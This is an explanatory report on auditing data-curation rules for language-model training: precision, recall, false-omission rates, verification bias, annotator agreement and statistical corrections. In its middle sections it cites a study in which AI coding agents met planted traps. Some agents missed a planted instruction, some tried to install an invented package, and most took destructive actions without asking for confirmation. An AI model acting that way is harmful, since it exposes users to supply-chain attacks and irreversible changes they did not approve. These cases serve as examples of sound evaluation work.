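# Measuring the precision and recall of data curation rules and auditing what they discard

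## What curation rules do and how their errors are counted

Data curation is choosing which of the available material a machine-learning model will train on. For large language models, most of that material is web pages, many of them from a public archive called Common Crawl. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at around 250 billion pages in late 2023, with three to five billion more added each month. No team can read that many pages, so developers start with curation rules, which are hand-written tests that keep or reject an item based on something a computer can count quickly, such as its words or punctuation marks. For example, a rule might reject pages under 50 words.

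The pool is the full set of items that the rules run on. Items that pass every rule make up the kept set, and items that at least one rule rejects make up the discard set. Developers train on the kept set and get to know it fairly well. They usually don't read the discard set, although some of it was worth keeping. Finding out how much takes human labels and a little arithmetic, and researchers define the terms in that arithmetic in two incompatible ways.

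### The rules of C4 and Gopher

Colin Raffel and colleagues built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from Common Crawl's pages of April 2019 and described it in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). Most of the text they started with was menus, error messages, gibberish and duplicates. Some of their rules deleted individual lines from a page. A line was removed if it did not end in a period, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark, if it had fewer than three words, or if it contained the word "Javascript", because many pages carried a warning to switch Javascript on. Other rules discarded the whole page if it had fewer than five sentences or contained the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", a curly bracket, which is common in program code and rare in prose, or any word from a public blocklist, the "List of Dirty, Naughty,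 Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". Dodge, Sap and colleagues later audited what the blocklist removed and reported in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) that it alone cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million.

Decent pages can fail these tests. A programming tutorial has curly brackets, most lines of a poem end without a full stop, and a clinic's page on sexual health will contain words from the blocklist.

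The other widely copied set of rules is the one DeepMind's researchers wrote for Gopher, a language model they presented in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). These rules reject whole documents.

| What the rule measures | A document fails if |
|---|---|
| Length | it has fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words |
| Word length | its words average under 3 or over 10 characters |
| Symbols | it has more than 0.1 hash signs, or more than 0.1 ellipses, per word |
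| Line shape | over 90% of lines start with a bullet, or over 30% end in an ellipsis |
| Letters | fewer than 80% of its words contain a letter |
| Common words | it has fewer than two of *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* |
| Repetition | it exceeds any of 13 limits, for example if over 30% of its lines are duplicates |

The Gopher team kept its rules this simple because it worried that the usual alternative, a classifier trained to prefer text that resembles Wikipedia or some other admired source, would erase dialects. The rules also worked, at least on average. Small test models that the team trained on filtered text predicted held-out text much better than models trained on the raw pages.

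Such rules measure only a proxy for what their designers want. *FineWeb2* (2025), which adapts the common-word test to many languages and still requires two common words per document, acknowledges that these words do not indicate quality, but that their absence suggests boilerplate, gibberish or a page in the wrong language. Albalak and colleagues note that hand-written rules look at surface counts and so lose some desirable text, which developers tend to accept as long as enough text remains. They also show that a rule designed for one kind of text can fail badly on another. One team collecting program code kept only files in which letters made up 15% to 65% of the characters, a test that would discard a great many books.

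Rejecting whole documents discards more good text, because passages worth keeping are lost with the clutter around them. To avoid this, *FLUX* (2026), a curation pipeline, removes single lines wherever it can.

### How much the rules remove

Rules of this kind are still used at very large scale. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI prepared the web text for its open language models. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl and had 38.7 billion, about 15%, left after applying the rules and a filter for English. Length tests removed 103.4 billion documents, symbol tests 56.5 billion, tests for internal repetition 32.1 billion, and the English filter only 6.2 billion. The tests ran one after another, so a very short page full of symbols is counted only under the length test. Computing for the whole step cost roughly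 $11,300, or about four and a half cents per million documents, which largely explains why developers like rules. The team's breakdown lists the number of documents removed and the computing time for every step, but not the number of mistakes.

A single rule can also remove much of the data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), three standard filters, each applied alone, left 28.2%, 45.3% and 50.4% of the data, and a fuller set modelled on an earlier corpus called RefinedWeb left 13%. These are percentages of tokens, the word fragments that models read, so they can't be compared directly with the Olmo 3 figures, which count documents.

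### Scoring a rule against human labels

Counting errors means comparing the rules' verdict on an item with its gold label, the human verdict of good or bad that serves as the reference. An item is good if it ought to be kept under the rule's written purpose. The comparison has four possible outcomes, two of which are errors: a false rejection is a good item in the discard set, and a false acceptance is a bad item in the kept set.

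In a hypothetical pool of 1,000,000 documents, the rules keep 200,000, and 90% of those are good. They discard the other 800,000, and 5% of those are good.

| | Gold label: good | Gold label: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules keep it | 180,000 | 20,000 (false acceptances) | 200,000 |
| Rules discard it | 40,000 (false rejections) | 760,000 | 800,000 |
| Total | 220,000 | 780,000 | 1,000,000 |

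Precision is the share of the kept set that is good, here 180,000 of 200,000, or 90%. The false-omission rate is the share of the discard set that is good, here 40,000 of 800,000, or 5%. Lawyers who review large collections of documents for evidence call this rate elusion. Each figure uses only one row of the table, so an auditor can estimate it by labelling a random sample from the set in that row.

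Recall, calculated from the "good" column, is the share of all good items in the pool that the rules kept. Here they kept 180,000 of 220,000, or 81.8%. The false-rejection rate among good items is 1 minus recall, or 18.2%. The 5% and the 18.2% count the same 40,000 documents but divide by different totals, so it helps to check which rate an author means.

These rules discard nearly a fifth of the good documents in the pool. A developer who looked through both sets could still be reassured, because nine in ten kept documents are good and nineteen in twenty discarded ones are bad. If the false-omission rate were 10% instead of 5%, the discard set would hold 80,000 good documents and the pool would hold 260,000. Recall would then be 180,000/260,000, or 69.2%, which is more than twelve percentage points lower.

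The reason is the size of the discard set. Write K and D for the sizes of the kept and discard sets, p for precision and f for the false-omission rate. Then

recall = pK / (pK + fD)

and for every good document the rules keep, they lose (D/K) × (f/p) others. In the example D is four times K, so a rate of 5% among the discards becomes 4 × 0.05/0.90, or about 0.22 good documents lost for each one kept. The harsher the rules, the larger the multiplier. In Olmo 3's case it is about 5.5. Nobody has published the error rates for that pool, but if they matched the invented ones, 90% and 5%, recall would be 76.5%. Each percentage point of false omission would stand for some 2.1 billion documents, many of them copies of one another, since the team removed duplicates only afterwards.

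### Why the share removed is no guide

The rules in the example remove 80% of the pool. That figure determines the row totals of the table, but not how many good and bad documents are in each row. If all 800,000 discards were bad, recall would be 100%. If a quarter of them were good and the kept set stayed the same, recall would be 47.4%. A pool that is mostly junk ought to lose most of its documents, and a rule that removes very few documents can still be wrong about nearly all the ones it removes.

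In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe an English web corpus they built at the company Meituan with a loosened version of the usual curation rules. The original thresholds would have kept 12.7 billion of their 39.1 billion documents, or 32.6%. The loosened rules kept 34.2 billion, which they give as 87.3%. They take the difference as proof that the traditional rules discard too much useful text.

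They may well be right, and their explanation is plausible. The test for letters, meant to catch garbled pages, also rejects pages full of formulas. But the retention figures aren't enough to confirm that they are right, because the extra 21.5 billion documents that the looser rules let in could be mostly good or mostly junk. The next stage of the same pipeline, a model that scores the quality of the writing, discarded 11 billion of the 34.2 billion. Finding out which set of rules was more accurate would require labels on the documents that the old rules rejected and the new ones kept.

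### Two meanings of precision and recall

Precision and recall both depend on which class counts as positive. In the definitions above, good items are positive, and keeping an item is a positive verdict. Work on removing harmful or unwanted text often uses a filter to find the text to remove. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), for example, used a blocklist to find text about AI, and it flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. In such work it is natural to call the flagged items positive. Albalak and colleagues do this when they describe legal and medical pages flagged by word blocklists as false positives. This report calls those pages false rejections.

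When rejection is the positive verdict, precision is the share of discarded items that deserved to be discarded, so low precision means good text was lost. Recall is the share of bad items that the filter removes, so low recall means junk remains in the kept set. A team that prefers recall to precision under this convention is willing to lose good text to remove more junk. If keeping is the positive verdict instead, the same preference means the team will tolerate some junk to keep more good text.

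Converting results from one convention to another is mechanical if the authors give their counts. Under the reject-as-positive convention, a true positive (TP) is a bad item discarded, a false positive (FP) is a good item discarded, a false negative (FN) is a bad item kept, and a true negative (TN) is a good item kept.

| Measure, with kept items as positive | How to get it from reject-as-positive counts |
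|---|---|
| Precision | TN / (TN + FN) |
| Recall | TN / (TN + FP) |
| False-omission rate | FP / (TP + FP), which is 1 minus their precision |
| False-rejection rate among good items | FP / (TN + FP) |

*RARE* (2026), a framework for testing document-search systems, is a useful example because it reports all four counts and states that failing an item is the positive verdict. A language model passed or failed candidate material for the test, and eight researchers judged 480 of the items by hand, 240 from each of two filtering stages. The first stage had 69 true positives, 51 false positives, 8 false negatives and 112 true negatives, which gives a precision of 57.5% and a recall of 89.6%. If keeping an item is treated as the positive verdict instead, the filter kept 120 items, of which 112 were good, so precision is 93.3%. It discarded 120, of which 51 were good, so the false-omission rate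 is 42.5%. It kept 112 of the 163 good items, so recall is 68.7%. This recall applies only to the sample, because the researchers drew equal numbers of passed and failed items regardless of their shares in the full pool.

So a filter with "high recall" discarded nearly a third of the good items in the sample. *RARE* defends the choice by arguing, reasonably, that a flawed question damages a test more than a missing one does. Someone assembling a training corpus would weigh those two errors quite differently.

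From here on, precision is the share of kept items that are good, and recall is the share of good items that are kept. We convert figures from work that uses a different convention, though sometimes we have to guess which convention was used. For example, Li and colleagues report an overall precision of 90% for their rules and a recall of 90% to 95% for high-quality documents. The recall clearly refers to documents kept, but the precision probably refers to documents removed, since they scored each rule by its "filtering precision" and dropped some rules that scored low.

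That "probably" matters because the two readings of the 90% figure imply very different error rates among the 4.9 billion documents the rules discarded. If the figure describes the discard set, a tenth of those documents were good. If it describes the kept set, and if the evaluation sample mirrored the pool, then 30.8 billion of the kept documents were good, and the stated recall implies that the rules discarded another 1.6 to 3.4 billion good ones. The false-omission rate would then be between 33% and 70%.

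## Building a human-labelled reference sample

With a few hundred human labels on the documents that Li and colleagues discarded, an auditor could tell whether about a tenth of them were good or at least a third. The labelling is routine, but the auditor must first choose what to ask the labellers and which documents to show them, and those choices determine which of the rule's errors the sample can reveal.

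### Turning the rule's purpose into a question

An auditor starts by writing down which text the developers want the rule to remove and which they want to keep. For example, C4's "Javascript" rule was meant to remove notices generated by a website's software. If it also removes a sentence about Javascript from a history of web browsers, that counts as a false rejection because the sentence isn't such a notice. Without a written purpose, the rule's author could argue that the removal was correct because the line contained the word.

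The rule's purpose should be turned into a question that annotators can answer by reading the item, without referring to whatever the rule counts. If annotators are asked whether a page is "too short", they will largely reproduce the 50-word rule, and its recall will look excellent. A better question is whether the page contains at least one complete statement that a reader could learn something from. That question lets annotators accept a 30-word dictionary entry and reject a 300-word navigation menu.

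Small differences in the wording of a labelling question can change the labels. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave AI coding agents small programming tasks, some with traps in them, and used text patterns to sort the agents' final messages by what they reported. One trap was a file recommending an invented software package, and the question was whether the agent had recognised the package as suspicious. In four of the 16 messages that the pattern matched, the agent had not. Three of those agents had tried to install the package and failed, and the fourth never mentioned it. If the question had been looser, such as whether the agent ended up without the package, all four would probably have been labelled as correct matches.

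Annotators also need a rule for doubtful cases. Dhuri's vaguest pattern was meant to match statements of what the agent had authority to do. A hit counted only if the statement would hold up when quoted in an audit finding, which ruled out 27 of the 64 hits.

Some web documents are borderline because the programs that extract text from web pages often damage it. A sound article may have garbled formulas or be missing half its paragraphs when the rules are applied. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 23.6 billion web documents labelled by subject, type and quality. Its scheme records extraction errors and missing content separately from the correctness and depth of the writing, and has an "indeterminate" label for documents that offer too little to judge. An auditor can adopt both practices. Under any scheme, annotators should read the extracted text,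 not the original web page, because the rule tested the extracted text and a model would train on it.

Two careful people will disagree about some items, so at least part of the sample needs a second reader. Dhuri labelled everything alone, so there is no way to tell how often another reader would have decided differently.

### Drawing the items and hiding the verdict

The auditor should draw the items at random from the pool before any rule has run, then run the rules on a copy and store the verdicts in a file that the annotators don't see.

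A sample drawn after the rules have run may suit other purposes, but it can't show how much good text the rules discarded. Hojel and colleagues tested their labelling model on 2,017 random documents, which they drew after rules on length, repetition and vocabulary had cut their English text from 34.8 billion documents to 23.6 billion. That was reasonable, because the model would only label documents that survived the rules. But those 2,017 documents can't show how many of the 11.2 billion discarded documents were worth keeping. The human labels collected for DCLM, another large web corpus, have the same limit because they also cover only text that had already passed filtering rules.

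The verdict is hidden because an annotator who knows a page was rejected may look for a reason to reject it. The risk is greater when the annotator wrote the rule or has a stake in the result. Dhuri had predicted that agents would write fewer bugs if they were given a page of coding rules. The raw output of the automatic bug checkers seemed to support this, with 11 suspected bugs from agents given no page, 14 from agents given a neutral page of the same length, and 6 from agents given the rules. Dhuri then read all 31 without knowing which group each came from, and judged every one a false alarm.

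Annotators can sometimes infer a rule's verdict even after that column is removed from the spreadsheet. Of the 687 messages in Dhuri's worksheet, 21 mentioned the rules file by name, which hinted at the group they belonged to, and Dhuri marked them as not blind. Similarly, an annotator who knows about the 50-word rule can infer its verdict on a 12-word page. It helps to recruit annotators who have never seen the rules and to shuffle kept and discarded items together.

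### Verification bias

Shuffling the two sets together also protects against a worse problem, which Dhuri's study illustrates. In its first round of labelling, the annotator didn't know which group each agent belonged to but did know the patterns' verdicts, because each question was asked only where a pattern had already raised a flag. Nobody checked whether an agent had asked a person for permission in words the pattern didn't cover. Dhuri noticed this gap, ran a broader pattern over all 687 messages and read the 70 new candidates, of which 68 were genuine. Many were requests for permission that the original pattern had missed because it did not match the phrase "decision needed from a person".

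The table gives the results for the three patterns that did worst. The recall figures follow from Dhuri's counts.

| What the pattern looked for | Hits | Hits confirmed | Genuine cases found in all rounds | Messages nobody read | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asked for confirmation before a destructive action | 7 | 7 | 28 | 16 | 16% to 25% |
| Agent pointed out a planted instruction | 16 | 16 | 27 | 18 | 36% to 59% |
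| Agent pointed out a planted package | 16 | 12 | 20 | 19 | 31% to 60% |

The first two patterns had perfect precision, but they missed at least three-quarters and two-fifths of the genuine cases, respectively. The upper recall figure in each row assumes that none of the unread messages, which neither the old pattern nor the new one matched, are genuine cases. The lower figure assumes that all of them are. The later rounds are also weaker because Dhuri had by then looked up which group each message came from, and the second round displayed the phrase that the broader pattern had matched.

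The errors were large enough to change a finding. The original pattern counted 7 of 45 runs in which agents asked for confirmation, and the extra reading raised that count to 28. The study's count of zero real bugs may also be too low, because it covers only the 31 places in the code that the checkers flagged and would leave out any bug they missed.

Medical researchers use the term verification bias when a test's result influences which cases get checked against the truth. The usual example is prostate cancer screening, which *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose blood level of a protein called PSA is above some threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so researchers know little about how many men below it have cancer. If they calculate accuracy from the biopsied men alone, they leave out the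 cancers the test missed. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes, the test's sensitivity (the medical name for recall) then comes out too high.

This mistake is easy to make, even for people who study accuracy professionally. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. An earlier review found that 26% of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980 had the bias and the investigators had not recognised it.

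A reference sample needs labels from both the set a curation rule keeps and the set it discards. Labels on the kept set alone include no false rejections, so any recall calculated from them will be 100%. If only the discard set is labelled, the sample leaves out the junk the rule kept. A developer who skims the finished training data and judges it good has informally labelled only the kept set.

### The correction of Begg and Greenes

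Auditors often label different fractions of the two sets, because labelling both equally would waste effort and a purely random sample of the pool may contain very few of the items they most want to see. This is harmless if the calculation accounts for the different fractions.

Begg and Greenes published the classic way of doing so in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the method. Among patients with a positive test, it finds the proportion with the disease in those whose true condition is known, and uses that proportion to estimate how many of the unchecked patients have it. It does the same for patients with a negative test.

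Suppose that annotators label 900 kept documents and 100 discarded ones from the hypothetical pool of a million described earlier, where the rules kept 200,000. They find 810 good documents in the first group and 5 in the second. Calculating recall directly from the labels gives 810/815, or 99.4%, which is badly wrong, because the sample contains nine kept documents for every discarded one and the pool contains four discarded documents for every kept one. The correction scales each group up to its real size:

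- kept set: 810/900 × 200,000 = 180,000 good documents
- discard set: 5/100 × 800,000 = 40,000 good documents
- recall: 180,000 / (180,000 + 40,000) = 81.8%

This is the earlier formula for recall, with precision and the false-omission rate estimated from labels.

The method assumes that, within each set, an item's chance of being labelled does not depend on anything connected with its quality. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* makes the equivalent point about patients. If doctors decide whom to check purely from the test result, the predictive values (the medical counterparts of precision and the share of discards that are bad) remain unbiased, but if doctors also consider other information about the patient, those values are affected. An auditor who scrolls through the discards and labels the ones that look interesting violates the assumption. The share of good documents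 among those labelled might be 30% when the true figure is 5%, and scaling up to 800,000 discards would then give an estimate of 240,000 good documents instead of 40,000.

The correction also cannot make up for scarce labels. If the annotators had found four good discards instead of five, the estimate would have been 84.9%, and with six it would have been 78.9%. In the simulation study that uses the PSA example, such corrections were inadequate when there were few false negatives. The correction cannot be applied if none of the discards are labelled.

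Kept and discarded pages also need to be labelled to the same standard. In a large study of lung scans for detecting blood clots, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had angiography, the reference test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on finding no evidence of a clot during follow-up. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites this study and warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones inflates the scan's apparent accuracy. A team runs a similar risk if experts label the kept pages and a cheap language model labels the discards.

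### Separate items for tuning and scoring

Labels can be used to improve a rule as well as to score it. A developer might try minimum lengths of 20, 30 and 50 words and choose whichever best matches the annotators' labels. But the chosen threshold will have matched best partly by luck, so its score on those same items will be too high.

*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this effect for a questionnaire that flags possible depression when a patient's score reaches a cutoff. The researchers simulated small studies by drawing many samples from a large database, and chose the cutoff that worked best on each sample. Compared with the accuracy in the full database, samples of 100 people overstated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points on average. The error was 4.9 points with 200 people, 2.2 with 500 and 1.8 with 1,000. Those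 figures apply to one questionnaire, but a word-count threshold tuned on 100 labelled pages is open to the same kind of error, and a rule with several thresholds has more ways to fit the sample by chance.

The remedy is to split the labelled items before anyone looks at them. Medical librarians do this when they write search filters. These are sets of search terms meant to find every study of a certain kind in a database, so they have much in common with curation rules. *Development and validation of paired MEDLINE and Embase search filters* reports using 115 studies already known to be relevant to write the filters and setting others aside for validation. By its calculation, the validation set needed at least 363 relevant studies to tell a recall of 90% from one of 85%. In the hypothetical pool only 22% of documents are good, so an auditor drawing at random would have to label about 1,650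 to find 363 good ones.

The same team took no more than 15 studies from any one medical guideline, so that no single topic would dominate. Auditors of web text could limit the number of pages per website for the same reason. They should also put each site entirely in one half of the split, because pages from one site share templates and stock phrases, and a threshold tuned on some of them will score misleadingly well on the rest.

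Once a developer has read the errors in the scoring half and changed the rule to fix them, those items have become tuning data. The revised rule then has to be scored on newly labelled items.

### Rules that work as written and measure the wrong thing

A rule can pass all the tests programmers normally write, which check that it behaves as described, and still be useless for its purpose.

In *Externalise the Memory*, Tu (2026) trained models to steer a simulated robot arm towards a cube. The training data included reasoning that a teacher model wrote before each move, and Tu wrote three rules to drop bad reasoning. The first checked whether the directions in a passage were consistent, the second compared the passage with the true geometry of the scene, and the third looked for empty statements. Three rounds of blinded audits of the dropped reasoning showed that the first two rules measured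 whether reasoning was coherent, not whether it was correct. A passage can easily be coherent and still send the arm the wrong way, or be clumsy and still be right.

Tu describes the precision of these two rules, judged by correctness, as low. Precision here is the share of dropped passages that deserved to be dropped, so the false-omission rate was high. The audit trail in the paper's appendix gives no counts, so readers can't calculate the loss or judge how firm the finding is, but it does list the repairs in order. Tu had decided at the outset to use a language model as judge if agreement in the audit fell below 85%. Tu then corrected how the first rule classified sentences, some of which were about past or intended actions. Better code could fix that fault, but it couldn't make the rules measure correctness instead of coherence, so Tu demoted both to advisory flags, which mark a passage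 without removing it. In the final version the third rule can't remove anything either, and all 2,791 training examples stayed in.

The audits could find the fault because they judged the passages on correctness, which the rules were meant to assess. If they had judged the consistency of the reasoning instead, the first rule would probably have scored well. The audits covered only passages the rules dropped, so they don't measure how much incorrect reasoning the rules kept. Tu didn't need that figure to decide that the rules should stop dropping passages.

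### Known-good sources as a cheaper substitute

Because labelling thousands of items is slow, an auditor can instead pick sources whose content is nearly all good, treat every item from them as good, and count how many the rule keeps.

Medical librarians use a version of this called relative recall. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* (Sampson, Zhang and colleagues, 2006) proposed it as a way to validate search filters. The librarian takes the studies already included in published systematic reviews and checks how many the filter finds, instead of reading whole journals to find every relevant study. According to *Development and evaluation of a search filter to identify prognostic factor studies*, the main advantage is that the method covers more journals and years than anyone could practically search by hand.

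Hojel and colleagues applied the idea to web pages by choosing 30 web addresses for code and 42 for mathematics. Each was the root of a site or section that people judged to be at least 90% on topic. A sample of about 104 million documents contained 330,934 pages from the code addresses and 16,199 from the mathematics addresses. The team then compared simple classifiers trained to recognise code or mathematics with filters based on their own subject labels, which a large language model had assigned.

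| Material | Filter | Recall on vetted sites | Share of all documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Subject label | 96.5% | 7.5% |
| Code | Subject label and document type | 94.9% | 4.8% |
| Code | Simple classifier | 25.2% | 6.4% |
| Mathematics | Subject label | 98.0% | 0.5% |
| Mathematics | Simple classifier, strict threshold | 74.6% | 3.8% |
| Mathematics | Simple classifier, loose threshold | 98.5% | 47.9% |

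The last column gives the share of documents kept, because a filter that keeps everything has a recall of 100%. The simple mathematics classifier matched the subject label's recall only by keeping nearly half of all documents. The share kept is still a poor substitute for precision, which can't be measured on known-good sites because they contain no labelled bad pages.

Much of the gap between 96.5% and 25.2% on code may come from the choice of sites. Hojel and colleagues present the simple classifier as a simple baseline. They trained it on documentation from package managers, the services that distribute software libraries, but most of their vetted addresses are forums and question-and-answer boards, such as Stack Overflow, Ask Ubuntu and the forum of Tom's Hardware. Posts asking for help with a broken program don't read like a reference manual. The classifier would surely have done better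 on a list made up mainly of documentation, and the gap between the two filters might have been much smaller.

Any list of this kind has similar problems. The 330,934 pages amount to far fewer independent tests, because pages on one site share a layout and a rule will often pass or fail nearly all of them together. The largest sites also dominate the total unless the auditor limits the number of pages from each. On-topic pages can also be low quality. Even a respected forum contains spam and abandoned threads, and correctly rejecting them lowers a rule's measured recall.

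The sites people think to put on a vetted list are well known and usually well maintained. A retired engineer's notes on a home page from 2003 may be just as useful to a model, but they won't be on anyone's list, and their odd formatting makes them more likely to fail a rule on punctuation or line length. Recall on vetted sites is quick to compute, and a low value is therefore a good reason to examine the rule. A high value is much weaker evidence that the rule works, because whoever wrote it probably had the same famous sites in mind.

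## When annotators disagree

The calculations so far treat every gold label as correct. But annotators make mistakes, and even careful people disagree about some pages. Even annotators who are right 95% of the time can nearly double an audit's apparent false-omission rate.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. The annotators who labelled web text for DCLM, for example, agreed 71% of the time. Raw agreement is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that occurs by chance. Two annotators who each rejected nearly every page without reading it would agree on nearly all of them.

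Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two annotators would agree if each assigned "good" and "bad" at random, in the same proportions as in their actual labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Suppose annotators A and B each recognise 95% of good pages and 95% of bad ones, and make their mistakes independently. They label 400 pages from the discard set of the running example, where 5% of pages are good. On average, their labels look like this:

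| | B says good | B says bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says good | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| A says bad | 19 | 343 | 362 |
| Total | 38 | 362 | 400 |

The two annotators agree on 362 pages, or 90.5%. Each calls 9.5% of the pages good, so chance agreement is 0.095² + 0.905², or 82.8%. Kappa is therefore (0.905 − 0.828)/(1 − 0.828), or 0.45, which many researchers would consider mediocre.

If the same two people labelled 400 pages of which half were good, they would again agree on 362, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.81. The annotators are equally accurate in both cases, but kappa is lower on the discard set because nearly every page there is bad, so two people would often agree by chance.

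High agreement can come with a low kappa in real data too. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether the dogs should breed. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18 because 52 of those 53 verdicts were "yes". When Kowalska and colleagues changed the agreed verdicts to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" and kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters agreed on 13 of 14 items and still had a kappa of zero.

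The low value still matters, though. At least one of A and B called 57 of the 400 discarded pages good, but both called only 19 of them good. Kowalska and colleagues suggest also calculating agreement separately for each label. For "good", this is twice the number of pages that both annotators called good, divided by the total number of "good" labels they gave. Here that is 38/76, or 50%, compared with 95% for "bad". The annotators agree much less about good pages than about bad ones, which an auditor looking for false rejections needs to know.

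Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and allows for missing labels. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels. For A and B it is also 0.45, and it too falls when one label is rare. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) followed written instructions to label texts from 14 political science studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of labels were positive, and alpha was below 0.45 although raw agreement was above 85%. An audit should therefore give raw agreement and the separate figures for each label alongside kappa or alpha.

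### How label errors distort recall

A and B each called 38 pages good when only 20 were. Across the whole discard set, annotators with their accuracy would recognise 38,000 of the 40,000 good documents, but they would also call 5% of the 760,000 bad ones good, which adds another 38,000. The false-omission rate would appear to be 76,000/800,000, or 9.5%, instead of 5%, and half of the apparent false rejections would be annotators' mistakes.

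In the kept set, the annotators would label 171,000 of the 180,000 good documents as good, along with 1,000 of the 20,000 bad ones. Apparent precision would fall from 90% to 86%, and apparent recall would fall from 81.8% to 172,000/(172,000 + 76,000), or 69.4%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a general formula for the direction of this bias. They study language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect, but the same arithmetic applies here. Label errors make shares below a crossover point look higher and shares above it look lower. The crossover point depends on the two error rates and is 50% when they are equal. Since the discard set is mostly bad and the kept set mostly good, label errors make the discard set look better and the kept set look worse, so the curation rules appear less accurate than they are.

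### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the auditor knows how often the annotators are wrong, the calculation can run backwards. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of good items that annotators recognise, and specificity (Sp) is the share of bad items that they recognise. Write f for the true false-omission rate and a for the apparent one. The pages labelled good are the good ones that annotators recognised plus the bad ones they got wrong, so

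a = Se × f + (1 − Sp) × (1 − f)

Solving for f gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

f = (a + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the discard set, the corrected rate is (0.095 + 0.95 − 1)/0.90, which recovers the true 5%. The same correction changes the kept set's 86% back to 90% and returns recall to 81.8%.

In practice the auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity, usually by testing the annotators on items whose true status is known from more careful work. Small errors in those estimates greatly affect the results. The table shows how the results change with the assumed specificity when the apparent figures stay the same.

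| Assumed specificity | Corrected false-omission rate | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 7.1% | 76.1% |
| 95% | 5.0% | 81.8% |
| 93% | 2.8% | 88.8% |
| 90% | −0.6% | impossible |

An auditor who tested the annotators on 200 bad pages would know their specificity only to within about three percentage points, which isn't enough to choose between the first three rows. Sensitivity matters much less here. If the auditor assumed 85% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would be 5.6%. Most of the test pages should be bad ones because the discard set contains so many of them. Lee and colleagues propose testing a few items of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest of the budget.

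Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, show how uncertain a corrected figure can be. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. Correcting for misclassification lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 3.7 percentage points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, which is based on only 32 women without HIV.

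A larger main sample doesn't solve this problem. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) discusses a Spanish survey in which about 5% of 61,075 people tested positive for COVID-19 antibodies. The test's specificity was between 96.5% and 100%. With the survey's sensitivity figure of 82.1%, the corrected share is 1.9% if specificity was 96.5% and 6.1% if it was 100%.

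Izbicki and colleagues also warn that the correction often gives negative values. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets these to zero. Such a zero means only that annotators' mistakes could account for all the "good" labels. It isn't evidence that the rules discarded nothing good.

The correction also becomes unstable when annotators do little better than guessing. It divides by Se + Sp − 1, which is then close to zero, so every error in the other figures is magnified. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking this number before trusting any corrected result. Fiedler also simulated measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another's. When the judge's accuracy differed enough between the two models, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

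Auditors could make the same mistake by measuring annotators' accuracy on kept pages and assuming it holds for discarded pages, which are often garbled and may be harder to judge. If specificity were 95% on kept pages but 90% on discarded ones, the apparent false-omission rate would be 14.3%. Correcting it with the kept-page specificity would give 10.3%, still about twice the true rate.

### Ways of settling a label

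The usual way to reduce labeling errors is to collect several labels per item and combine them, most simply by majority vote. If three annotators were as accurate as A and B and made errors independently, their majority vote would be right on 99.3% of pages. The apparent false-omission rate would be 5.7% and apparent recall 79.8%, both close to the true values. The vote helps much less if the annotators tend to make the same mistakes.

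A cheaper option is to have two annotators label everything and an expert decide only where they disagree. In the 400-page example, the expert would read 38 pages. If the expert were always right, the apparent false-omission rate would be 5.2%. The remaining error would come from pages that both annotators mislabeled, which the expert never sees.

Experts aren't always right, and they disagree most about the pages they are most likely to be sent. Nakamura and colleagues asked five political scientists to label texts in their own specialities, 20 texts for each of two studies. The experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on the half of the texts where language models' labels had largely matched, but only 60% of the time on the half where those labels differed most.

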